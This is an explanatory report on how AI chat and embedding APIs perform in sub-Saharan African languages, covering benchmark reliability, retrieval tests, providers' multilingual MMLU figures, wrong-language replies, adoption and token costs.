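Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the raters' order one time in six and reach a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The correlations are therefore almost no evidence of whether BLEU works better for Fongbe than for Hausa. The ratings are more informative, since the difference between about 4 and about 2 out of 5 is too large to result from which 50 sentences were chosen.

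Finding raters is also harder for some languages than for others. The Fongbe speakers rated their own reading 3.0 out of 5 and their writing 2.0, while the Hausa speakers rated theirs 4.0 and 3.5. Schools in Nigeria and Niger teach written Hausa, but few people learn to read Fongbe at school. A fluent speaker who rarely reads the language may miss a wrong tone mark or think a correct sentence looks odd.

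### Errors in the reference texts

Scores that compare output with a reference are reliable only if the reference is correct. Adjovi and colleagues took their references from large collections of sentence pairs gathered automatically from the web. They checked 50 reference pairs and rated their quality at 2.94 out of 5 on average. About a third were religious, and 6% had severe faults. One "Fongbe" reference was Chinese written in Latin letters, and another was a string of corrupted characters. A perfect Fongbe translation would score close to 0 against either.

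Scores also varied between samples, even though both were drawn at random from the same collection. In Fongbe, Gemini's BLEU was 7.2 on 2,500 sentences and 4.7 on 10,000, while Claude's fell from 5.0 to 2.5. In Hausa, Gemini was level with GPT-4o Mini on chrF++ in the smaller sample and three points behind in the larger one. The paper recommends at least 2,500 sentences for a stable ranking, more than twice the size of the FLORES-200 test set. Cleaner references would probably reduce the number needed.

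FLORES-200 is far better than this because professional translators produced it, but it has errors too. In 2024 Idris Abdulmumin and other researchers published corrections to its Hausa, Northern Sotho, Tsonga and Zulu texts, where they had found inconsistencies and inaccuracies serious enough to affect test results. When a model translates into Zulu, an error in the Zulu text makes a correct translation look wrong. When it translates out of Zulu, a faithful translation of the faulty sentence won't match the English reference. Either way the score falls, and the gap with French or English looks wider than it is.

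The same errors carry over to the topic and reading tests, which were published before the corrections appeared. The topic labels come from the English sentences, so a Zulu sentence keeps its label even if the translation is wrong. One mistranslated word seldom hides a sentence's topic, so the errors probably have little effect on topic scores. They are more likely to affect reading comprehension scores, since a question may depend on a single number or name. If the translator got that detail wrong in the Hausa passage, a model that reads Hausa perfectly will choose the wrong answer.

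## Tests of embedding APIs

Researchers have tested embedding APIs far less than chat APIs. Google's Gemini Embedding 001 seems to be the only commercial embedding model with published scores across many African languages. The evidence on OpenAI and Voyage AI comes from a few hundred questions in Kinyarwanda. The evidence on Cohere consists of search test results in Swahili and Yoruba from early 2023, when its classification service was also scoring poorly on African news headlines.

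### From a text to a search result

Embeddings of only three numbers are enough to show how a search works. Suppose that an advice service has embedded three passages, and a farmer asks in English how to rid goats of worms. The API turns the question into (2, 2, 1), and the passage about goats is already stored as (6, 3, 2). Their cosine similarity is

(2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2) / (3 × 7) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

where 3 and 7 are the lengths of the two lists, √(4 + 4 + 1) and √(36 + 9 + 4). The service does the same for every passage and returns the nearest. The last column of the table shows what could happen if the farmer asked the same question in a language that the model barely knows.

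| Passage | Embedding | Question in English (2, 2, 1) | Question in a weak language (−1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating worms in goats | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Registering a small business | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Opening a savings account | (0, 3, 4) | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The two questions mean the same thing, but their similarity is only 0.44, and the second farmer gets advice on savings accounts.

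For classification, a developer embeds some labelled texts and trains a small classifier, which learns a weight for each number in the embedding. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, a text's score is its first number minus its third. The goat passage scores 4 and the other two passages score −4, so positive scores can mean "farming" and negative scores "money". The English question scores 1, so the classifier sends it to the farming desk. The other question scores −3 and goes wrongly to the money desk. Adding labelled examples in the weak language can fix this, because the classifier can learn what embeddings that language's farming texts get. This fix isn't available for plain search, which doesn't learn from labelled examples.

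A model can also place the embeddings of different texts close together, as XLM-RoBERTa does with Fongbe, so that tiny differences decide the ranking. In a collection that mixes languages, a question in Fongbe may bring up unrelated Fongbe passages ahead of the right passage in French.

Neither failure is visible in the output, so detecting either one requires a test with known right answers. A search for the ten nearest passages always returns ten, and in the table the wrong answer's score of 0.93 looks as good as the right answer's 0.95.

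Such tests use two main scores. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10) gives a question 1 if the highest-ranked correct passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on, with 0 if it is outside the top ten. nDCG@10 adds up 1/log₂(rank + 1) for each correct passage in the top ten and divides by the highest possible sum. If a question has only one correct passage and it ranks third, the question scores 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5. Both scores run from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply them by 100.

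### Swahili and Yoruba in MIRACL

MIRACL is a search test in 18 languages, with questions that native speakers matched to Wikipedia passages. *Evaluating Embedding APIs for Information Retrieval* (Kamalloo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Cohere's multilingual model on 17 of them. It left out OpenAI's embeddings because the company did not recommend them for languages other than English. The table gives nDCG@10 for four of the languages. BM25 is a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. mDPR is an open embedding model.

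| Language | Questions | BM25 | mDPR | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 119 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.762 |
| Swahili | 482 | 0.383 | 0.299 | 0.611 |
| French | 343 | 0.183 | 0.435 | 0.462 |
| German | 305 | 0.226 | 0.490 | 0.436 |

Cohere scored higher in Yoruba than in any of the other 16 languages, but that doesn't show it handles Yoruba better than French. Each language has its own collection of passages, and Yoruba's is the smallest in MIRACL, so a system has fewer wrong passages to rank above the right ones. *Extending English IR methods to multi-lingual IR* (2023) reports a system that placed every relevant Yoruba passage in its top ten, which it did in no other language. Comparing systems within one language is fairer, and Cohere scored about twice as high as mDPR in both Swahili and Yoruba.

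The BM25 score of 0.019 for Yoruba must be a mistake. Kamalloo and colleagues also had Cohere reorder BM25's top 100 passages, which raised the score to 0.629. That is possible only if those 100 included a relevant passage for at least 63% of the questions, in which case even shuffling them at random would have scored about 0.03.

Translation worked better still. In *Extending English IR methods to multi-lingual IR*, translating the Yoruba text into English and searching in English reached 0.827.

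### AfriMTEB and AfriE5

In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) assembled 38 datasets in 59 languages. One kind of task directly tests whether translations have similar embeddings by having the model pick out a sentence's translation from a pool of sentences in another language. Other tasks involve search, grouping texts by topic, or training a small classifier on the embeddings. A smaller version, AfriMTEB-Lite, covers nine languages in nearly all of its 12 tasks.

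Uemura and colleagues also adapted an open model, mE5-large-instruct, to the same nine languages and called the result AfriE5. They took English sentence pairs from inference datasets, had NLLB translate them, and kept about 60,000 pairs that SSA-COMET rated 0.75 or higher. Training then pulled matching sentences together and pushed others apart. For a sentence q with match m, it reduced

loss = −log( e^(cos(q, m)/0.02) / Σ e^(cos(q, p)/0.02) )

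where the sum runs over m and all the other sentences p in the batch. Dividing by 0.02 makes small differences matter. If the match is closer than a rival by just 0.05, its term in the sum is e^2.5, or about 12, times as large. A second part of the loss taught the model to imitate the scores of a slower ranking model.

Some pairs had one sentence in English and the other in an African language. Without these pairs, scores for matching translations fell by two to three points. A looser quality filter kept about 434,000 pairs and produced a slightly worse model, while a stricter one kept only 7,463 and produced a much worse one.

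The table shows part of the AfriMTEB-Lite results, averaged over the nine languages.

| Task | Gemini Embedding 001 | AfriE5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the passage that answers a question | 83.6 | 77.7 | 68.3 |
| Intent classification | 83.9 | 75.4 | 67.7 |
| Natural language inference | 75.3 | 69.0 | 58.8 |
| Matching translations (FLORES-200) | 88.1 | 91.2 | 58.3 |
| Topic classification | 69.2 | 72.0 | 53.5 |
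| Grouping sentences by topic | 34.6 | 45.7 | 20.9 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 63.1 | 63.7 | 49.7 |

Training on African languages mattered more than model size. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 14 points below AfriE5, which has fewer than one billion.

AfriE5's lead over Gemini is too small to mean much. Each model won six of the 12 tasks, and three of AfriE5's wins come from the same set of topic-labelled sentences, scored in three ways. If those three tasks count as one, Gemini leads by 67.7 to 66.8. Uemura and colleagues tested whether AfriE5's gains over mE5 could be due to chance, but did not run the same test against Gemini. On the full 59-language benchmark, AfriE5 led by 62.4 to 60.6, again because of its scores on matching translations and grouping texts by topic.

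Gemini was better than AfriE5 at search in eight of the nine languages, all except Oromo, but AfriE5 is free and better at matching translations. Either can be a good alternative to a chat API for sorting requests by intent. GPT-4o averaged 78.4 on that task across the 14 languages of AfroBench-Lite, without the labelled examples needed to train a classifier on embeddings.

AfriMTEB has no English scores, so it can't show how far Gemini's embeddings fall short of their English quality.

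### OpenAI and Voyage in Kinyarwanda

One study, *KinyaColBERT* (Nzeyimana and Rubungo, 2025), does allow a comparison with English. Its dataset contains Kinyarwanda farming advice on 1,025 topics from Rwanda's agriculture board. Five annotators wrote questions that a farmer might ask a call centre, sometimes with greetings and introductions. The researchers tested each API on 329 of these questions, then again after translating the dataset into English with Google Translate. The table shows MRR@10, multiplied by 100.

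| Model | Kinyarwanda | English | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | 25.0 | 77.6 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI, large | 33.4 | 82.7 | 49.3 |
| Voyage, base | 70.1 | 79.3 | 9.2 |
| Voyage, large | 72.3 | 82.4 | 10.1 |

OpenAI's and Voyage's large models scored about the same in English, but Voyage's scored more than twice as high in Kinyarwanda. OpenAI's large model put the right topic in its top five for 91% of the English questions but only 46% of the Kinyarwanda ones, so a chatbot built on it would often answer Kinyarwanda questions with the wrong advice.

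Voyage's gap is less certain. On a separate set of 196 questions, its large model scored higher in Kinyarwanda (66.7) than in English (52.1). The annotators wrote about 20 questions per topic, and the two sets share no topics, so the first set probably covers only about 16 topics and the second about 10. A few difficult topics could therefore change the scores substantially. OpenAI's large model scored lower in Kinyarwanda than in English on both sets, by 25 points on the smaller one.

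Nzeyimana and Rubungo's own model, KinyaColBERT, scored 89.1 in Kinyarwanda, higher than any API did in English. It splits Kinyarwanda words into stems and affixes, and gives each word its own embedding instead of one for the whole passage. It then matches every word of the question with the closest word in the passage and adds up the similarities. KinyaColBERT had an advantage over the APIs because it was trained on about 19,000 similar questions. But an older multilingual model with the same training scored only 62.9, below Voyage, so the training questions can't fully explain KinyaColBERT's score.

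Specialised models also did well in Amharic. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) reports an MRR@10 of 0.775 for an Amharic model with 110 million parameters. The best multilingual model tested, Snowflake's Arctic Embed, reached 0.659 with five times as many parameters. Arctic Embed is an open model, so the result doesn't show how well Google's or Voyage's API would do on the same passages.

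### Searching across languages

CIRAL pairs English questions with passages from African news sites and blogs in Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba, with 80 to 100 questions per language. Word matching alone hardly works because an English question shares little more than names with a Hausa passage. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Reranking with Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2023) describes a workaround, which is to translate either the questions or the passages, run BM25, and have a language model reorder the top 100 results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) also tries multilingual embedding models for the initial retrieval. There appear to be no published CIRAL scores for the current embedding models of OpenAI, Google, Cohere or Voyage.

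*AfrIFact* tests search in ten African languages and English, but only with open models. Its health documents exist in all 11 languages, and the systems had to find the document behind a claim. Scores fell by roughly 50 to 70% when they had to find every language version instead of only the one in the claim's language. AfriE5 did best on the largest collection, with an nDCG@10 of 0.298 for English claims and an average of 0.222 for African-language claims. A system that always ranked the version in the claim's language first but found no translations would score 0.22.

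In a second test, the systems picked out the sentences in a document that supported or refuted a claim. On health, the best score was 0.788 in English, while the best average across the African languages was 0.407. On culture and news, BM25, a word-matching method, averaged 0.542 in the African languages and beat all six embedding models, including AfriE5 at 0.521. The annotators wrote these claims from the documents and probably reused some of their words, which favours BM25. Still, BM25 is free, so it is worth trying before paying for embeddings.

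### What lists of supported languages are worth

Google Cloud's *Text embeddings API* lists "supported" and "evaluated" languages separately for the older model text-multilingual-embedding-002. The supported list includes Hausa, Igbo, Amharic, Somali and Zulu, but the only sub-Saharan languages on the evaluated list are Swahili and Yoruba. The 18 evaluated languages are the same 18 in MIRACL, so Google probably evaluated the model only on that search test.

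For Gemini Embedding 001 there is a single list. The table sets it against Uemura and colleagues' scores for the model.

| Language | On Google's list | Search | Matching translations | Topic classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 92.7 | 91.4 | 73.4 |
| Amharic | Yes | 91.1 | 91.3 | 71.7 |
| Zulu | Yes | 86.6 | 90.3 | 71.3 |
| Hausa | Yes | 86.5 | 90.0 | 69.7 |
| Xhosa | Yes | 86.3 | 90.4 | 71.0 |
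| Kinyarwanda | No | 86.0 | 90.1 | 73.7 |
| Igbo | Yes | 80.3 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 75.0 | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| Oromo | No | 68.2 | 77.8 | 57.2 |

Oromo, which is not on the list, scores lowest in every column. But Kinyarwanda, also unlisted, beats Igbo and Yoruba in all three columns and has the highest topic score of the nine languages. A developer who relied on the list would rule out Kinyarwanda and accept Yoruba, whose search score is 11 points lower.

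The other companies' claims are harder to check, because the published scores are for older models:

| Company | Newer model | Languages claimed | Latest African-language scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Embedding 2 | Over 100 | Previous model, in AfriMTEB |
| Cohere | Embed 5 | Over 100 | 2022 model, in Swahili and Yoruba |
| Voyage | voyage-4 | 27 | Earlier model, in Kinyarwanda |

The claim about Google's model comes from *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), and the figure for Voyage's comes from Microsoft's catalogue entry, *voyage-4 Embedding Model*. Cohere's *Supported Languages* says that performance may vary across languages but gives no scores. The number of languages a provider lists is also a poor guide to performance. An earlier Voyage model's list of 27 languages probably leaves out Kinyarwanda, yet that model handled it far better than OpenAI's did.

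A developer can check a language such as Wolof by copying AfriMTEB's translation test. The developer embeds a few hundred FLORES-200 sentences in English and Wolof, then counts how often the Wolof sentence nearest to an English one is its translation. A low count is a clear warning, but a high count is weaker evidence because the sentences are public and the model may have trained on them.

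## Providers' own figures and evidence from use

Embedding providers mostly list languages without giving scores for them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their chat models, in system cards (the documents that accompany new models) and in developer documentation. These models' scores in Swahili and Yoruba have risen steeply since 2024, but the two companies seldom publish figures for other sub-Saharan African languages. There is much less evidence of what happens when people use these systems in African languages.

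### Scores on translated MMLU

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The knowledge questions in *IrokoBench* also come from MMLU. OpenAI published scores by language with GPT-4 in March 2023. It translated the questions with Microsoft's Azure Translate, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). OpenAI later had professionals translate the test into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and Anthropic adopted those translations.

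The table gives accuracy in percent. The Claude scores come from an early version of Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual Support*. The 2025 scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model card has no English scores, so the last column uses French as the baseline.

| Model | Release | English | French | German | Swahili | Yoruba | French minus Yoruba (points) |
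|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (machine-translated test) | March 2023 | 85.5 | – | 83.7 | 78.5 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Late 2024 | 81.5 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 52.7 | 37.6 | 40.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | – | 83.7 | 80.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | – | 87.4 | 86.7 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 16.6 |
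| o3 | April 2025 | – | 90.6 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 12.6 |

With this many questions, chance moves a score by only about half a point either way. The GPT-4 row is hard to compare with the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 in English but scored lower in Swahili, possibly because GPT-4 was better at Swahili or because the machine-translated questions were easier.

Among OpenAI's 2025 models, the gap between French and Yoruba scores fell from 20.0 points to 12.6, but all three models made 2.2 or 2.3 errors in Yoruba for every error in French.

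GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI's system card describes its multilingual scores as generally on par with those of existing models. The article *GPT-5* in the trade magazine MultiLingual compared the scores with o3's. GPT-5's reasoning version scored marginally higher than o3 in Swahili and Yoruba and slightly lower in French, so the gap between French and the two African languages narrowed only a little.

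### Scores as a share of English

Later versions of Anthropic's page give each score as a percentage of the same model's English score instead of as accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 37.6% accuracy in Yoruba becomes 46.1%, or 22% once the score expected from guessing is subtracted from both the Yoruba and English scores. The early version nevertheless described Claude's performance as consistent across English, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba.

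The table combines scores from three later versions of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*. One covers the 3.5 and 3.7 models, another covers models from 4 to 4.5, and the newest covers the 2026 models. English is 100 in every row.

| Model | Release | Test | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Late 2024 | OpenAI's translations | 95.3 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | OpenAI's translations | 96.2 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
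| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | OpenAI's translations | 96.9 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | OpenAI's translations | 97.1 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | OpenAI's translations | 97.9 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | OpenAI's translations | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | OpenAI's translations | 95.7 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
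| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | 97.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | 98.7 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | Global-MMLU | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

On these figures, Claude Fable 5.2 answers MMLU questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English. Haiku, the smallest and cheapest line, improved most. In October 2025, Haiku scored far below Sonnet in Yoruba but within two points of it in French, so the choice between them mattered much more for a Yoruba service. The 2026 Haiku scores higher in Yoruba than Opus 4.1, a flagship model of 2025.

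Part of the jump may come from the change of test. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, and its translations were assembled differently. The effect of the switch is unknown because no model appears on both tests, but it is unlikely to explain all of Haiku's rise of 34 percentage points.

### Test conditions

Anthropic ran the newest tests with the model's reasoning at its maximum setting, where it writes the most text before answering. Few developers would pay for that on every customer message. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which other companies sell through APIs, shows how much the setting matters:

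| Reasoning setting | French | Swahili | Yoruba | French minus Yoruba (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.6 | 59.9 | 49.7 | 29.9 |
| Medium | 83.3 | 69.3 | 58.1 | 25.2 |
| High | 84.6 | 72.3 | 62.4 | 22.2 |

Raising the setting from low to high added 5.0 points in French and 12.7 in Yoruba. If Claude behaves the same way, a developer who uses a lower setting to save money will see a wider gap than Anthropic's table shows.

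Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer, up to 1.7% of the questions behind any score. This matters when the gap is so small. Suppose Fable 5.2 scored 95 in English. Its Yoruba score would be 93.6, a gap of 1.4 points. In the worst case, if Anthropic had left out the full 1.7% of Yoruba questions and no English ones, counting them as wrong would lower the Yoruba score to 92.0 and widen the gap to 3.0 points, which is still small.

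MMLU is also close to its ceiling, so the gap was bound to narrow somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0 across all 42 languages, up from 93.6 for Fable 5. Newer models may also have trained on OpenAI's Yoruba translations, which have been public since 2024.

### Languages missing from the tables

Global-MMLU includes nine languages from sub-Saharan Africa: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Shona, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic tested its models on all 42 of the benchmark's languages, so it must have scores for all nine, but its documentation gives scores only for Swahili and Yoruba.

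The average in the system card is a poor guide to the other seven African languages. The average for the 33 languages from elsewhere is unpublished. If it was 95, the nine African languages must have averaged about 90.3 to give the overall figure of 94.0. If it was 96, they must have averaged about 86.7.

Google's figures have the same problem. The multiplex blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models* reproduces scores Google reported for its Gemini 3 models on Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages. Each model gets one score for all the languages.

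OpenAI went further once. For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company worked with outside researchers and language facilitators on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They developed a new reading test and translated two existing ones, including ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. OpenAI gives these ARC-Easy scores, each from about 500 questions:

| Model | English | Amharic | Hausa | Northern Sotho |
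|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 6.1 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 42.7 | 58.5 | 37.4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing in Hausa and Northern Sotho. It scored 6.1 in Amharic, far below guessing, probably because it often gave no answer that the scoring program could recognise. GPT-4o mini did much better in Amharic and Hausa. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10.5 points in Northern Sotho and by 13.6 in English, so the gap between the two languages widened.

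OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o narrowed the gap in these languages, and it published the tests. A year later, the multilingual section of the GPT-5 system card reported only results on translated MMLU, which does not include Amharic, Hausa or Northern Sotho.

A shortage of test questions doesn't explain the omissions. Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) had people translate about a million words of test material into Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Northern Sotho, Shona, Southern Sotho, Tswana and Tsonga. Any company could run its models on this material, which includes the college medicine, clinical knowledge and virology sections of MMLU.

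Results in Swahili and Yoruba are a poor guide to performance in other African languages. Adelani and colleagues note that the few reasoning tests that cover any African language have usually included Swahili, the most widely spoken native African language, and say that such tests give a misleading picture of performance in most others. In their results, GPT-4o did far worse in Twi, Wolof and Ewe than in Swahili or Yoruba, and no company table includes any of those three.

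Some reports overstate the problem. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) cites research on six language models under a heading that calls 98% of African languages "unsupported". That would leave roughly 40 of about 2,000 languages supported. These presumably include Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, so the share of people without a supported language is much smaller than 98%.

### Tasks missing from the tables

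In MMLU, a model reads a question and picks one of four answers. The companies' scores therefore don't measure whether Claude or GPT-5 can write a clear letter in Yoruba or translate a leaflet into Swahili. Both tasks are usually harder for these models than reading. Anthropic writes in its system card that Claude's "output quality varies by language".

The questions also come from an English-language test with a strong American slant. A high Swahili score shows that a model can handle the test's subjects in Swahili, but not that it knows Tanzanian land law or the symptoms of a local crop disease.

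Independent tests on other tasks still show gaps. *AfrIFact* found them for GPT-5.2, a newer model than o3 and GPT-5. No comparable independent result appears to exist for Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether its near-parity on MMLU extends to such tasks.

### Replies in the wrong language

A model can understand a question and still answer in a language the user doesn't read. In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues tested for this by prompting GPT-4o in the African languages of FLORES-200 and using a language-identification program to check whether each reply was in the language of the prompt.

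GPT-4o did well in Swahili, as it did in French and Portuguese. It often failed in Fon, Sotho, Swati, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara, typically by switching to English. All six are in FLORES-200, so they have more test data than most African languages.

The score mainly measures the language of GPT-4o's reply, though the report treats it as a measure of how well the model understands each language. A correct English answer to a question in Fon would count as a failure, while a fluent Swahili reply with wrong facts would count as a success. A low score could also mean that GPT-4o refused to answer.

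The identification program makes mistakes too. If a model always replied in Swati but the program mistook a fifth of the replies for Zulu, a closely related language, the model would score 80%. Northern Sotho, Southern Sotho and Tswana are also easy to confuse, so the low scores for Sotho and Swati are less certain than the others. Azime and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the identification program.

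GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude typically replies in the user's language, but Anthropic still advises developers to name the reply language in the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation. Naming the language is an easy fix if the model can write it but defaults to English. It won't help a model that can't write Bambara, and it may replace a usable English answer with a bad Bambara one.

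### The speaker questionnaire

Azime and colleagues also asked native speakers and local technologists in several countries about digital services in their languages. Most found it hard to locate online material in their own language, though a few called it "somewhat easy". Respondents described translation tools as scarce or poor, and they often doubted the quality of Google Translate, the tool they mentioned most. Some pointed to community projects such as Nkowaokwu, for Igbo, and the Academy of Ewe Language.

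The researchers call these responses interviews in the report's introduction, but they collected them through a Google form. They don't say how many people responded or how they found them. An online form reaches only people with internet access, and this one probably attracted people who already cared about language technology. Farmers who speak only Oromo would be unlikely to fill it in.

The answers show that some speakers have these complaints, and they could help in choosing questions for a larger survey. They can't show what share of Hausa or Ewe speakers would agree. The questions were also about digital tools in general, so the answers are weak evidence on chat APIs.

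### Language and AI adoption

If models work badly in a language, its speakers may use them less. Comparing AI use across countries is a poor test of this, because countries where few people use AI also tend to have lower incomes, less reliable electricity and slower or more expensive internet access. These conditions would limit AI use even if models worked perfectly in local languages.

Microsoft researchers used a regression to try to separate these influences in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025). After adjusting for socioeconomic and demographic differences, they estimated that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower in countries where low-resource languages predominate. This is a relative reduction, so a country expected to have 10 users per 100 people would have about 8.

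This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured. Countries with low-resource languages may also differ in whether people can pay for subscriptions in local currency, or in how many local firms build services on these models. National averages also don't show who uses AI or in which language. Many users in Lagos or Dakar probably write to chatbots in English or French, so a national figure is weak evidence about AI use among people who read only Yoruba or Wolof.

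A stronger test is possible because models have improved more in some languages than in others. Claude's small model improved greatly in Yoruba between October 2025 and 2026. If quality drives adoption, use in Yoruba should have risen faster after the change than use in a language where the model had not improved, among people with similar incomes and internet access. Providers have the usage records to check this.

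### Field services and harm

Errors could hurt people most in health, farming and education services, and most of the available work on these services is still preparatory. In *Lessons from advancing African language AI*, the non-profit CLEAR Global describes test sets of farming questions in Kikuyu, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Hausa, Fulfulde, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba and Igbo, which it built with the company Gooey. These questions are closer to what a farmer would ask than those in MMLU. The test sets can be used to check whether a model gives the advice an expert would give, but finding out whether farmers understood the advice, followed it and got a better harvest would require a study of farmers.

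CLEAR Global also supported a competition in Kenya in which entrants built systems to predict how clinicians would respond to medical scenarios. The best of more than 8,000 entries scored 0.442 on a measure of word overlap with the clinicians' answers. This measure is a poor guide to patient safety, because a correct answer in different words would score low and a dangerous one in similar words could score high.

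On 18 March 2026, The Economist published an article headlined "Top AI models underperforming in languages other than English". Chair (2026) responded for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds and builds language data, in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*. Chair argues that some drops in accuracy are large enough to raise safety concerns, and that a health system with good advice in English but weaker advice in Shona, Hausa or Zulu would hold patients to unequal standards. Chair gives no scores from The Economist's test and doesn't report a case in which a patient received worse care because of the language. Comparing models on set questions couldn't provide such a case either.

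The table separates what researchers have observed from the harm that people infer.

| Problem | What researchers observed | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | GPT-4o often failed to reply in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara | Users misread the answer or give up |
| Bad translation | Speakers rated three models' Fongbe between 1.0 and 2.2 out of 5 | Someone relies on a wrong translation |
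| Wrong farming advice | OpenAI's large embedding model put the right topic in its top five for 46% of Kinyarwanda questions | A farmer follows the wrong advice and loses animals or crops |
| Lower adoption | AI use is about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages | Poor model quality is the cause |

The failures in the first three rows are well documented, but they happened in tests. How often they reach the public depends on the service. A clinic's chatbot might reduce the risk by translating each question into English first, showing its answers to a nurse, or accepting only Swahili, where the models are strongest. The risk could also be higher than in benchmarks, because real messages are messier than test questions and a wrong answer in fluent Hausa is hard for patients to detect.

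To document harm, researchers would need to follow people who used the same service in different languages and compare the advice they received and what they did with it. They would also need to know what those people would have done without the service, because for someone several hours from the nearest clinic, the alternative to a mediocre answer in Hausa may be no advice at all.

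## What token counts do to price, context and accuracy

Providers charge by the token, and the same text takes more tokens in African languages than in English. OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-4o and GPT-5 (the program that splits text into tokens) produces about one and a half times as many tokens for a Swahili text as for its English version, and nearly six times as many for an Amharic text. The extra tokens raise the price, slow down replies and use up more of the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. It is much less certain that they also make the answers worse.

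### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, so the vocabulary starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. A program then searches a large training text for the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens in cl100k, the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 200,000 in its successor, o200k.

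Suppose the training text contains "water" 50 times, "later" 20 times and *maji*, the Swahili for "water", twice. The pairs "at", "te" and "er" each occur 70 times, so the first three merges build the token "ater". The fourth merge makes "water" and the fifth makes "later". If the vocabulary is then full, "water" is one token and *maji* is still four. Three more merges would turn *maji* into a single token.

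Real vocabularies also favour whatever is common in the training text. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues pointed out in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that GPT-2's tokeniser had a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which looks like the labels of a web page run together. The same tokeniser split the common Arabic word for "why" into separate letters.

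The script also affects the token count. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter in the Ge'ez script takes three. "The water is clean" is four tokens, one per word. The Amharic version, ውሃው ንጹህ ነው, has eight letters and two spaces, or 26 bytes in total. A tokeniser that had learned no Ge'ez merges would need 26 tokens for it, and one with a token for each letter would need about ten. Latin-script languages can have a milder form of this problem. For example, the Yoruba letter *ẹ́* takes five bytes, while *e* takes one.

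In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of script from the effect of scarce training text. They trained tokenisers on the same content in each language, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. Some scripts still needed many more tokens than others, so equal amounts of training text would narrow the differences but not remove them.

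Petrov and colleagues found that English text would take only 10% more tokens if cl100k kept a third of its vocabulary for English and used the rest for other languages.

### Token ratios

Petrov and colleagues counted the tokens in about 2,000 FLORES-200 sentences per language. With the cl100k tokenizer, every other language needed at least about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many. Ahia and colleagues found that summarising news with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Amharic and Telugu as in English.

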